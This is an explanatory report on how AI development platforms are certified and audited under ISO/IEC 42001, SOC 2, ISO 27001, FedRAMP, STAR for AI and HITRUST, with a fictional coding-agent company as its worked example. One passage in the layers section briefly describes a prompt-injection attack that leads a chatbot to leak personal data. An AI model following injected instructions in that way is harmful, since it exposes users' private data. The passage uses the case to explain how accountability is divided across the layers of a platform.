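# Third-party certification of AI development platforms: what the audits test and whether they keep up with changing models

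## What is being certified, and who stands behind the certificate

An AI development platform is a service on which other people build AI products or software. It may be a hosted model accessed over the internet, a cloud service that offers several suppliers' models, or a coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software on a user's instructions. Few customers can inspect such a service themselves, so many rely on third-party certification. An outside body examines the supplier and formally states that a named object meets a named standard, usually for a fixed period.

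Most of the best-known suppliers now hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) lists AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders. The certificate confirms that a company has a process for finding and managing AI risks, which may be useful for a buyer to know. CEPA adds that it does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

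### The layers of a platform

An AI product usually has four layers, often from different companies. The bottom layer is the model, the trained network that turns a prompt into text or code. The second is a cloud service that stores and runs the model and lets customers send it requests. The third is an agent framework or building tool, which gives the model instructions and access to other software. The top layer is whatever the customer builds with the other three, such as a bank's chatbot.

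Industry frameworks divide the stack at roughly these points. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) lists 243 control objectives (a control is a measure that reduces a risk and that an auditor can check). It separates model providers, cloud providers, application providers and AI customers, and places an "orchestrated service provider" between model and application. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) define this middle role as supplying the platforms and orchestration layers that integrate and govern models. Many coding platforms fit this role. One firm can also hold several roles, as Anthropic does by training models, serving them to developers and selling a coding agent.

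Security failures show most clearly why the layers matter for certification. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, gives the example of a prompt injection, an attack in which someone feeds a model instructions that override its intended ones. The attacker gets a customer-service chatbot to reveal personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it. The cloud platform is accountable for isolating its tenants from one another to contain the damage. The application developer should have checked inputs and kept the chatbot away from the personal data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot should have classified that data and prepared for incidents.

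CoSAI lists security credentials (SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the US government's FedRAMP) among the duties of the platform provider. In this incident, the data would still leak even if the provider held all three and met their requirements.

### Who assesses, and what the words mean

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published jointly by the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, classifies assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the supplier checks itself. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest as a user, as a customer's security team does. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no user interest in what is being assessed. An internal audit that a consultant runs on the supplier's behalf is still first-party if the supplier controls the consultant's work.

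An audit gathers information about an object and evaluates it against requirements fixed beforehand. Attestation follows, when someone issues a statement, based on a decision, that the object fulfils the requirements. ISO/IEC calls this a declaration when the supplier issues the statement and certification when a third party does. Accreditation is third-party attestation that formally demonstrates that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Accountants use "attestation" differently. Their attestation report, of which SOC 2 is the main example, is a signed opinion on a company's controls that the reader has to weigh, not a pass certificate.

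"Assurance" is the loosest of these terms. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, applies it to ways of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, whether developers, deployers or outsiders do the work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assurance more sharply from auditing. In that paper, an audit looks at a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance also covers the processes behind those outcomes and continues throughout the system's life. By that definition, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit hardly qualifies as an audit, because it mainly examines processes.

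They also treat anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party. Read literally, this would include a company's own internal auditors, whom the ISO/IEC definition excludes. A buyer who sees "third-party assessed" in a brochure should ask which definition the supplier is using.

Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. The document also leaves out the concept of compliance. Claiming to meet a standard is therefore different from claiming to obey a law, and one counts as evidence for the other only if a legislator, a regulator or a contract provides for this.

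### From the standard to the buyer

AWS's certificate for AI management shows the chain from the standard's writers to the customers. ISO and IEC wrote the standard, and Schellman Compliance, a certification body, audited AWS against it. The ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman and, according to AWS, belongs to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), the worldwide association of accreditation bodies.

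The organizations that write standards don't check whether companies meet them. ISO issues no certificates and forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification, so a firm that advertises itself as "certified by ISO" is mistaken. But standards writers do decide what certifiers and auditors will look for. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but omits the heating element can't provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety, however honest the testing. Similarly, a certificate for information-security management can't assure a buyer that a coding agent writes safe code.

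Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. India's accreditation board, NABCB, for example, uses a form called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certifier cites the document in which it meets each requirement, on matters such as competence, impartiality and complaints, and an assessor marks compliance yes or no. Assessors may also observe the certifier's audit of a client, but they do not redo the certifier's audits.

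Accreditors are checked largely by themselves and each other. Carnahan and Phelps explain that these bodies declare their own conformity with the standard for accreditation, which is a first-party statement, and that peer assessment by similar bodies adds some confidence. The assessment of accreditors is therefore less independent, in the strict sense, than the assessment of the certifiers they accredit.

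Of the parties behind the certificate, only the certification body examines the company from outside. Under the rules in the NABCB form, it audits in two stages before certifying, returns for surveillance audits in the first and second years, and audits the system again in the third. It checks samples, and only within the agreed scope. Even within that scope, a client may withhold source code or raw data as confidential, and the audit can go ahead if the certification body judges that it can audit the system adequately without them.

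The audited company proposes the scope, runs internal audits and must tell the certifier "without delay" about major changes to its management system. The certifier depends heavily on that notice between visits. The certification does not cover what customers do with the platform. AWS, for example, tells its customers that they remain responsible for defining their scope, implementing controls and demonstrating conformity.

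A buyer can confirm that a certificate is genuine through the IAF's database, CertSearch, or by asking the certifier. The buyer also has to check whether the certificate covers the product being sold, and nobody else in the chain does this.

### How to read a certificate

IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016), a set of slides from an American accreditation body, lists what every management-system certificate must show, including the client and its location, the standard and its edition, the scope, the dates, an identification code and the certifier. The specimen below follows that list, using a fictional company and certifier.

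| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Certificate number | AI-0417 |
| Client | Lintwhistle Ltd, Bristol, United Kingdom |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
| Scope | The artificial intelligence management system supporting the development and operation of Lintwhistle Build, a hosted coding agent that uses third-party language models, at the Bristol site. Excludes the plug-in marketplace and preview features. |
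| Statement of Applicability | Version 2.1, 12 January 2026 |
| Dates | Certified 2 March 2026; expires 1 March 2029 |
| Issuer | Pellworth Certification Ltd, accredited by UKAS |
| Note | This certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. |

The certificate covers the management system "supporting" Lintwhistle Build, not the agent itself. Pellworth's auditors looked at how the company runs the agent, such as who approves a release and what staff do with a complaint. Pellworth had to print the note to this effect in the last row because ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 rules for certifiers of AI management systems, requires that information on every such certificate. A badge on the agent's login page reading "certified AI product" would break the rules on marks that IAS summarises. Real scope statements use similar wording. ServiceNow, which sells workplace software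 with AI agents, describes its certificate as "limited to" the management system supporting its AI, including agents and tools that draw on its own and other companies' models.

The year 2023 identifies the edition of the standard the auditors used. The certificate's scope also has to match what the buyer plans to use. Lintwhistle's certificate does not cover plug-ins installed from the marketplace or preview features. The phrase "third-party language models" may bring Lintwhistle's way of choosing and monitoring those models into scope, but the certificate is not evidence of how their makers trained them.

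Exclusions like these are common. The list of services under AWS's ISO security certificates, last updated on 25 February 2026, includes Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, but excludes Bedrock Marketplace. The list covers well over a hundred services, including the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. The AI management certificate is much narrower. AWS announced it in November 2024 for four services (Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe), which did not include Q Developer. A team choosing a coding assistant would therefore learn very little from the statement "AWS is ISO certified", which would be true of either certificate.

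The Statement of Applicability is the company's own list of the controls it applies, with its reasons for leaving others out. According to the NABCB form, this document defines the scope of certification, but the certificate gives only its version number. A buyer who wants to know which controls the auditors considered must ask Lintwhistle for version 2.1 of the statement.

Lintwhistle's three-year term matches the normal certification cycle, and in 2027 it would be sensible to ask for the result of the latest surveillance audit. Some certifiers have printed one-year expiry dates, partly to make sure clients pay for the next visit. European Accreditation (2026) ruled that this practice does not conform to the requirement on expiry dates.

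A certificate's recent date can also mislead. EY CertifyPoint (2025) reissued AWS's certificate under STAR, the Cloud Security Alliance's assurance programme, with the date 13 August 2025. It expired less than four months later, on 30 November 2025, because the certification cycle had begun in November 2022. Its Statement of Applicability dated from September 2024. The certificate referred readers to a page on AWS's website for the list of covered services, and AWS can update that page without a new certificate. In the small print, EY CertifyPoint disclaims any assurance about the certified organisation's performance and any immunity from legal obligations.

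The last items to check on a certificate are the issuer and the accreditation mark. Under the resolution in IAF's *Accredited MS Certification Document* (2016), a management-system certificate counts as accredited only if it displays the accreditation symbol or names the accreditation body. Accreditation is voluntary, and ISO points out that an unaccredited certifier may still be reputable. The buyer then has to judge the certifier's competence without an accreditation body's assessment.

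An accreditation mark alone does not show that a certifier is accredited for a particular standard, since certifiers earn accreditation for each standard separately. UKAS, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, publishes a schedule for each certifier it accredits, and Pellworth's should list ISO/IEC 42001. According to CEPA, UKAS first accredited a certifier for that standard, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026. A UKAS mark on an AI management certificate from 2024 would predate that accreditation and need an explanation.

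### Schemes by object

ISO/IEC 42001 is one of several schemes, and their names are a poor guide to what the auditors examine. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents and the products built on them. In the European Union, member states designate organisations called notified bodies to carry out some of the legal checks on high-risk AI systems. California designates independent verification organisations, which are auditors with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models. Their work concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

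The schemes overlap in content. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that version 1.1 of the AI Controls Matrix comes with mappings to AIUC-1 and the EU's AI Act. A mapping lets a company reuse evidence it has already collected, but one certificate does not substitute for another, because each scheme still has its own examiner and its own definition of what is being certified.

| Object | Example | Evidence |
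|---|---|---|
| Company | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, such as the one Anthropic (2025) announced | Policies, risk assessments and records, which auditors sample against the standard |
| Security controls | SOC 2 report on a cloud platform | An accounting firm's examination of the controls, with a signed opinion |
| Product | AIUC-1 certificate for an AI agent | Results of deliberate attacks on the product, with a review of its safeguards |
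| Legally regulated system | Notified-body assessment under the EU's AI Act | Technical documentation and the supplier's quality management, checked against legal requirements |
| Frontier developer | Audit by a Californian independent verification organisation | Expert assessment of the risks of the developer's systems or models |

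## Auditing how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records it uses to govern its work with AI. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which share their headings and core wording with ISO's older standards for quality and information security. An annex adds 38 controls. Auditors check a company against the clauses and against the controls it has decided to apply.

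### The requirements

A company first has to work out which AI systems it develops, provides or uses, what they are for, which laws apply and whose needs matter. It also has to decide whether climate change is a relevant issue. It then sets the boundaries of the management system and writes them down.

Senior managers have to adopt an AI policy, provide resources and make someone responsible for keeping the management system in line with the standard. If the system covers only one division, the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), defines "top management" as the people who run that division. The chief executive of a large cloud company may therefore have no part in the audit of its AI products.

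The most substantial requirements concern risk assessment. The company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It identifies risks to its AI objectives, estimates the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, judges the likelihood where it can, and compares the results with its criteria. It then decides how to treat the risks, and a designated manager has to approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. The method must be able to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when staff repeat it, so an auditor can object to a risk score that nobody could reproduce.

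In a separate AI system impact assessment, the company has to consider how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. For a coding agent, foreseeable misuse would include writing malware, and ordinary use might put insecure code into a hospital's booking system. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, expect companies to do this assessment first and use it to decide which risks to examine. Both work for Schellman, the firm that certified AWS.

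*The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024), by the certifier Schellman, describes the later clauses, which cover what happens once the plans exist. The company has to repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and whenever something significant changes. It has to control planned changes, review the results of unintended ones, and keep a check on outside products the system depends on. People who do not run the management system have to audit it internally, and senior managers have to review the results. When the company fails to meet a requirement, it must correct the failure and look for the cause.

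### The 38 controls and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A groups its controls under nine objectives. The table gives examples for Lintwhistle, the fictional company that makes a hosted coding agent and whose specimen certificate appeared earlier.

| Area of Annex A | What Lintwhistle might show an auditor |
|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | An AI policy that its managing director has approved |
| A.3 Internal organisation | A named owner for the agent and a way for staff to raise concerns |
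| A.4 Resources | An inventory of the models, data, tools, computing power and skills it relies on |
| A.5 Impact assessment | A record of who could suffer if the agent writes insecure code |
| A.6 Life cycle | Specifications, test results, release approvals and event logs |
| A.7 Data | The origin and quality checks of any data it uses to adapt a model |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | User documentation and incident notices |
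| A.9 Use of AI | Rules for its own staff when they use AI tools |
| A.10 Suppliers and customers | Its checks on the companies whose models it uses |

A company does not have to apply all 38 controls in Annex A. It decides which controls its risks call for, checks them against the annex for omissions, and adds its own where the annex falls short. It records the outcome in the Statement of Applicability. A company may leave out a control because its risk assessment shows no need for it or because no outside requirement demands it, and may limit the exclusion to a single AI system. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

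Certifiers sometimes describe the required controls more strictly than the standard does. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, lists compliance with the 38 controls among the requirements for certification, but the standard's definition of the Statement of Applicability allows for fewer. In a later article that is closer to the standard's text, Sigman and Manimbo expect most of the controls to apply to any organisation, but to an extent that depends on its role.

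Lintwhistle might exclude a control on training data because it trains no models. That reason would be fair until the company began using its customers' code to adapt a supplier's model. The Statement of Applicability is useful mainly because it lists such reasons, which a buyer can compare with what the company now does.

### The audit in order

The first task is to agree the scope, which the company has a lot of freedom to set. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that a single department can count as the organisation. According to Schellman's *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024), companies usually build the scope around the services they sell, because customers ask for the certificate.

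The company also has to declare its role. An AI producer designs, builds or trains AI systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. An AI provider offers products or platforms that use them. A firm that builds a coding agent on OpenAI's models is a customer of OpenAI and a provider to its own clients. Schellman advises such a firm to seek certification as a provider, because the audit then covers how the firm vets and monitors OpenAI, under area A.10.

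Stage 1 normally takes one or two days, according to Sigman, and tests whether the management system is ready for a full audit. The auditor reads documents including the business context, the AI policy and objectives, and the scope, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a note to clients from the certifier LRQA. LRQA then gives the client a report that grades any problems by severity, along with a detailed plan for the second visit.

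In stage 2, auditors check whether staff do what the documents describe. This takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope. Auditors interview employees, watch processes and collect records. Because they check samples, they learn more by choosing which releases to examine than by accepting examples the company has prepared.

Auditors class each nonconformity, a failure to fulfil a requirement, as major or minor. The company has to correct these failures before the certifier issues the certificate. *ISO 42001 Evidence*, an assessor's guide on the website of the software vendor Teleport, describes companies that failed because they couldn't show that they followed their procedures consistently, "not the week before the assessment".

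It is less clear how long a company must have followed its policies and procedures before it can be certified. AIQI Consortium considers that a new firm can be certified before it is fully operational if its policies, procedures and governance structures are in place and it can show evidence of them. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a first certificate whether it rests on a short operating history or on years of records.

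The yearly surveillance audits are shorter than the full audit required for renewal and concentrate on operation, performance evaluation and improvement, plus a sample of the Annex A controls. AWS, which was certified in November 2024, reports that it passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. For the Annex A controls, that result applies only to those sampled that year, which the announcement does not identify.

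### Evidence for one control

Control A.6.2.4 covers verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it does what its users need. According to Cyberday's *A.6.2.4*, a compliance vendor's paraphrase, a company must document procedures for both and specify how and when to use them. The control does not supply the tests. *Controls and implementation*, a set of University of Edinburgh teaching slides on the standard, says that the life-cycle controls put requirements on the process but "leave many details undefined". The implementation guidance in Annex B consists mostly of "should" statements.

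Suppose Lintwhistle's procedure covers every new model version it puts into its coding agent. Before release, the agent must complete at least 85% of 400 internal coding tasks and pass a scan for known security flaws. Engineers at two customers must also have tried it on real projects. The tasks and the scan are verification, and the customer trial is validation.

During stage 2, the auditor asks for the log of the past year's eleven releases and picks three. For each one, Lintwhistle has to produce the test plan, the results, the exact version tested, and the name of the person who approved the release, with the date. The auditor compares those dates with the deployment records. The auditor might also ask the release manager what happened the last time a version failed, since a procedure that has never blocked a release warrants closer examination.

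Two of the releases followed the procedure. The third scored 93%, but its tests finished two days after the new version went live. That is a nonconformity regardless of the score, because the procedure required the results before release. Lintwhistle would have to find out why the release went ahead and change its process, perhaps by having its deployment software block any version without a signed test report.

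Missing evidence is also a problem. The assessor in Teleport's guide distinguishes three failures: staff carried out a control but kept no proof, they kept proof that nobody can tie to a person or a time, or the control never existed. "From the outside, all three look identical," the assessor writes. If an engineer at Lintwhistle ran a careful test but kept no record, the engineer's memory of it would not help the company much.

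The other life-cycle controls provide some of the surrounding evidence. AI Verify Foundation (2024), which maps the standard to Singapore's AI testing framework, lists controls on requirements and specification, design records, deployment, monitoring, technical documentation and event logs. An auditor can follow one release through all of them. For instance, if Lintwhistle's specification never stated what the agent should do with a customer's passwords, a perfect test score against that specification would not show whether the agent handles them properly.

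### Certificates that platform companies hold

The main suppliers describe their certificates in varying detail. The table draws on OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* and the other suppliers' announcements and compliance pages.

| Company | What the published scope names | What it omits or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, in the roles of AI producer and AI provider | Which products and models |
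| Anthropic | No formal scope; the certificate appears on a list for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API | Whether it covers the consumer plans, which have their own list |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Which services and models within them |
| Microsoft, office software | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Microsoft's developer platforms |
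| Microsoft, cloud and security | Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot | GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant |
| AWS | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, as announced in November 2024 | Amazon Q Developer and Amazon SageMaker |

OpenAI's wording is the broadest because it includes the models themselves and the consumer version of ChatGPT. It describes a "management system covering" them, beside a badge that reads "ISO 42001 Certified". OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) does not show whether the certificate covers Codex, the company's coding assistant. The table, updated on 28 July 2026, lists Codex and seven other enterprise products against SOC 2 and two ISO standards for security and privacy, but it has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The front page of OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four ISO certifications, but not ISO/IEC 42001.

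Anthropic's public listing also leaves unclear whether its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers all use of Claude Code, its coding agent. The list that includes the standard is for commercial products, and Anthropic sends people who use Claude Code through a Free, Pro or Max account to a different page. The certificate may still cover them, because a company can organise its help pages differently from its audit. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a date and a description of the standard but no scope. Readers who need to check the scope can request the certificate itself through Anthropic's Trust Center.

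Google's documentation is more helpful to someone choosing a coding assistant because it lists ISO/IEC 42001 for Gemini for Google Cloud, the product family that includes Gemini Code Assist. AWS's omission of SageMaker is the most surprising in the table. SageMaker is a service for building, training and deploying models, and Schellman uses it as an example of what an AI platform provider offers. Red Hat, by contrast, holds a certificate for OpenShift AI, which has much the same functions.

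Automation Anywhere, a smaller company that sells software for automating office work with AI agents, has the most complete public statement of what its certification covers. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) covers all the AI-based automation products that the company delivers to customers. The scope includes the company's own models and the outside models it uses through Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex and two AWS services. The certificate also lists the teams involved, from engineering to procurement, and gives the version and date of the Statement of Applicability.

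This certificate covers software hosted in cloud environments that Automation Anywhere manages, which would seem to leave out a copy that a customer runs on its own machines. It lists the roles of AI provider and AI user. Under Schellman's reading of the roles, a company that develops its own models is normally a producer too, so a buyer might ask how the audit dealt with those models.

A customer that wants a certificate for its own use of Copilot has to engage its own assessor, according to Microsoft.

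### Process and performance

The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that a company can satisfy it and still sell a poor model. The standard's text largely supports this, because it lets the company set its own AI objectives, criteria for acceptable risk and tests. A note to the definition of a control also says that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

A competitor of Lintwhistle could require its agent to complete only 60% of a similar set of tasks and still earn the same certificate, as long as it documents the threshold, runs the tests on time and keeps the records. The two certificates would look alike, and neither would include the required completion rate, which is the number a buyer most wants to know.

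The auditor has some grounds for challenging the lower figure. If the competitor promises reliable code for hospitals in its AI policy, a 60% pass mark is hard to reconcile with that promise. The company must also consider consequences for individuals and societies in its risk assessment, not only lost sales. But these arguments work only if the figure conflicts with the company's own documents or the company skipped a step in its assessment. A company that openly records modest ambitions and a high tolerance for risk is much harder to fault.

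Defenders of the standard reply that a process can govern models built after the audit. A platform may replace its models several times during a three-year certificate. A test of this year's model reveals little about next year's, but a rule that every model must pass its tests before going live applies to both. A numerical pass mark in a standard published in December 2023 could only have been calibrated to the models of that time. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia makes a similar case to CEPA, arguing that "rigid, prescriptive regimes" such as the EU's AI Act struggle to keep up with the technology. His point about timing holds, though he is not a neutral witness, since Synthesia has turned to ISO's standards.

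The reply is a good reason to certify the process, but it does not show that the process produces good models. How strong a reason it is depends on what happens between auditors' visits. A model that a company releases in March and withdraws in October may never appear in an auditor's sample. The company's tests also have to keep pace with what new models can do. If Lintwhistle's 400 tasks become so easy that every version scores 99%, staff can follow the procedure perfectly and learn almost nothing from it. The standard's requirement to review performance should lead someone to notice this, but does not guarantee it.

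AIQI Consortium reports that no widely adopted standard fully addresses how to keep a model's performance consistent when a company retrains it or changes the underlying technology, so auditors also lack a common measure for this. It suggests ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring performance, as a useful reference, along with drafts that would cover measures for language systems, such as the detection of false statements. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a company to adopt measures like these, but including them in its management system would make its results easier to compare with a competitor's.

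A certificate is better evidence that a company has test criteria and records, at least for the systems in scope, than that its models are good. A buyer can ask to see those criteria and records. The most useful ones to request are the current release thresholds, the test results for the version on sale, and the records of any model released in the past year that had failed the company's own thresholds. A certified supplier that cannot find these records will also have difficulty with its next surveillance audit.

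## Security reports and what customers inherit from a platform

Cloud companies were hiring outsiders to examine their security long before ISO/IEC 42001 appeared. Accountants have issued System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports since 2011, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Most large AI platforms now offer one, often alongside an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Both cover how a supplier protects its systems and its customers' data. A buyer can learn more about daily operations from a SOC 2 report than from an AI management certificate, because the report lists the auditor's tests and the controls that failed them.

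### SOC 2

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, publishes the trust services criteria for these reports. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki points out that a report can cover any combination of the five. She therefore objects to "SOC certification" badges, which suggest that every company went through the same examination.

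AWS's *SOC FAQs* list four categories for its SOC 2 report, leaving out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely, accurately and on time. Microsoft lists all five categories for GitHub Copilot. This does not necessarily mean that an auditor checked Copilot's code suggestions, though a buyer could easily read it that way. Auditors judge processing against what the supplier has committed to deliver, and a coding assistant can deliver a buggy suggestion promptly and intact.

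A Type 1 report covers the design of a supplier's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. If only two named managers may approve access to customers' code, for example, the auditor for a Type 1 report checks that this rule exists and makes sense. A Type 2 audit also involves sampling approvals from the period and checking who signed them. Copilot had only Type 1 reports in spring 2024. That December, GitHub (2024) announced Type 2 coverage of the Business and Enterprise versions for the period from 1 April to 30 September.

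The supplier's managers write much of the report. They describe the system and assert that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. The accountant adds an opinion and, in a Type 2 report, the tests and their results. The opinion is the first page to look for. In Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, an auditor recalls a document that a client's software supplier had passed off as a SOC 2 report. It had a system description, a management assertion and a list of controls, but no opinion signed by an accounting firm.

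The best result is an "unqualified" opinion, which means that the auditor has no material reservations, though some controls may have failed. Suppose the auditor of Lintwhistle, the fictional maker of a coding agent, checks 25 employees who left during the year and finds that two kept their access for nine days. The auditor lists this as an exception, but the opinion may still be unqualified if, for example, other controls blocked those accounts from reaching customers' code. Lintwhistle can add a reply saying that it has fixed the problem, but the auditor hasn't necessarily tested the fix.

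How the auditor tested each control also matters. Journal of Accountancy warns that a rushed report may rely too heavily on "inquiry", which means asking the client and accepting the answer. Inspecting deployment records gives much stronger evidence than asking an engineer whether someone reviews releases.

Only specified parties, such as customers, may use a SOC 2 report, because it describes the supplier's defences in detail. Many suppliers also publish a SOC 3 report, a shorter version without the detailed tests.

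The current SOC 2 criteria predate today's AI platforms. Companies can fit AI risks into them, as Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* recommends, but some do so more thoroughly than others. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes a draft revision with new "points of focus" on prompt manipulation, the poisoning of training data, model monitoring and automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the revised criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. The effect may be modest, because points of focus illustrate the criteria and a company does not have to meet each one.

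The AICPA is also consulting on the criteria for describing a system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Better descriptions would help buyers of AI services, who often need to know which models a product uses and who hosts them.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP

ISO/IEC 27001 predates ISO/IEC 42001 and applies the same process to security risks. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, from staff screening to backups. The certificate does not include test results, so a buyer usually learns more from a Type 2 report on the same service.

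GitHub added Copilot Business and Enterprise to its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in May 2024. It said it develops and operates them with the same security processes as its other products (GitHub, 2024).

The edition of the standard is also worth checking. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' policy pages, has a copy of GitHub's trust page that lists "ISO 27001:2013" beside documents dated 2026. Certifiers had to move their clients to the 2022 edition by the end of October 2025. The label may be out of date, and the certificate itself would show which edition applies.

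Under the established procedure of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for cloud services, an independent assessor tests a service against controls from a NIST catalogue, with more controls for more sensitive data. The customer, a federal agency, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise its own use. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, but each makes its own decision. The supplier must keep scanning for weaknesses and reporting on them, and an assessor tests the service again each year. In 2025 FedRAMP introduced a faster route, called 20x, that relies more on automated evidence.

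Some suppliers run a separate edition of their service for government. A private company that uses the ordinary edition can't assume that the government edition's authorisation covers it.

### Schemes written for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance has extended the older audits with an AI scheme. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. Virtualization Review reports that a new domain on model security contains 13 controls, which cover the integrity of models, the protection of their weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and security while a model runs. A companion questionnaire has 320 questions for suppliers about how they meet the matrix.

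Suppliers publish their results through a programme called STAR for AI. At Level 1, the supplier answers the questionnaire itself and can pay for an automated check of the answers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the checked version as a "Level 1 certification" that involves no third-party audit. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, this is a supplier's declaration.

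Level 2 does require an outside examination. The supplier extends an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit or a SOC 2 engagement to cover the matrix. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to achieve Level 2 when it launched in November 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* describes an "initial version" from that time, whose requirements included an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a completed questionnaire. The alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) has since given certifiers a method for scoring how well a company implements and manages the controls. A Level 2 listing from 2025 may therefore rest on less examination of individual AI controls than one from late 2026.

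Much of the audit evidence still consists of documents. One of the first checks in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* is whether a company has policies specifically for model assurance and tracks their versions.

HITRUST, a US organisation that began with the security of health data, offers a narrower scheme. Unlike ISO, it both writes the requirements and issues the certificates, after reviewing an outside assessor's work. HITRUST (2024) offers the AI certificate only as an addition to a general security assessment, with the version called ai1 added to either of the two smaller assessments and ai2 to the largest.

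HITRUST's scheme adds as many as 44 requirements for AI security. According to HITRUST's *Key aspects of this assessment and certification at a glance*, they apply to the model, the AI platform and any specialised computing hardware. A company that passes still has to deal with AI privacy, ethics and transparency by other means. HITRUST's *AI security requirements* explains that the AI requirements also leave out ordinary security threats, such as source code leaks from badly configured repositories, because the general assessment covers them.

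According to HITRUST (2024), ai2 requires an average score of at least 62 in each domain of the combined assessment, including the domain's AI requirements. An average can hide a weak result, so a customer worried about a particular attack would do better to ask for the score on the relevant requirement.

### How a customer inherits controls

A company that builds on a platform inherits a control when it relies on the platform to operate that control. For instance, a start-up that rents computing power doesn't need guards for a data centre because the cloud provider has them. When its own auditor asks about physical security, the start-up can point to the provider's SOC 2 report.

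Before relying on the report, customers have to check that it covers the services they use and the dates that matter. As of late 2026, the periods covered differ widely between schemes.

| Scheme | Object | Main evidence | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of a service's controls | Accountant's opinion | One date |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and operation of a service's controls | Accountant's opinion, tests and results | A past period, often 6 or 12 months |
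| ISO/IEC 27001 | Management system for information security | Certifier's audit of samples | Three years, with yearly surveillance |
| FedRAMP | Cloud service for federal agencies | Independent tests and an agency's decision | Continuing, with regular reports and yearly tests |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | AI service | Supplier's own answers | The date of the answers |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | AI controls added to an existing audit | Outside assessment against the matrix | Follows the underlying audit |
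| HITRUST ai1 or ai2 | Security of a deployed AI system | Assessor's tests, which HITRUST reviews | One year for ai1, two for ai2 |

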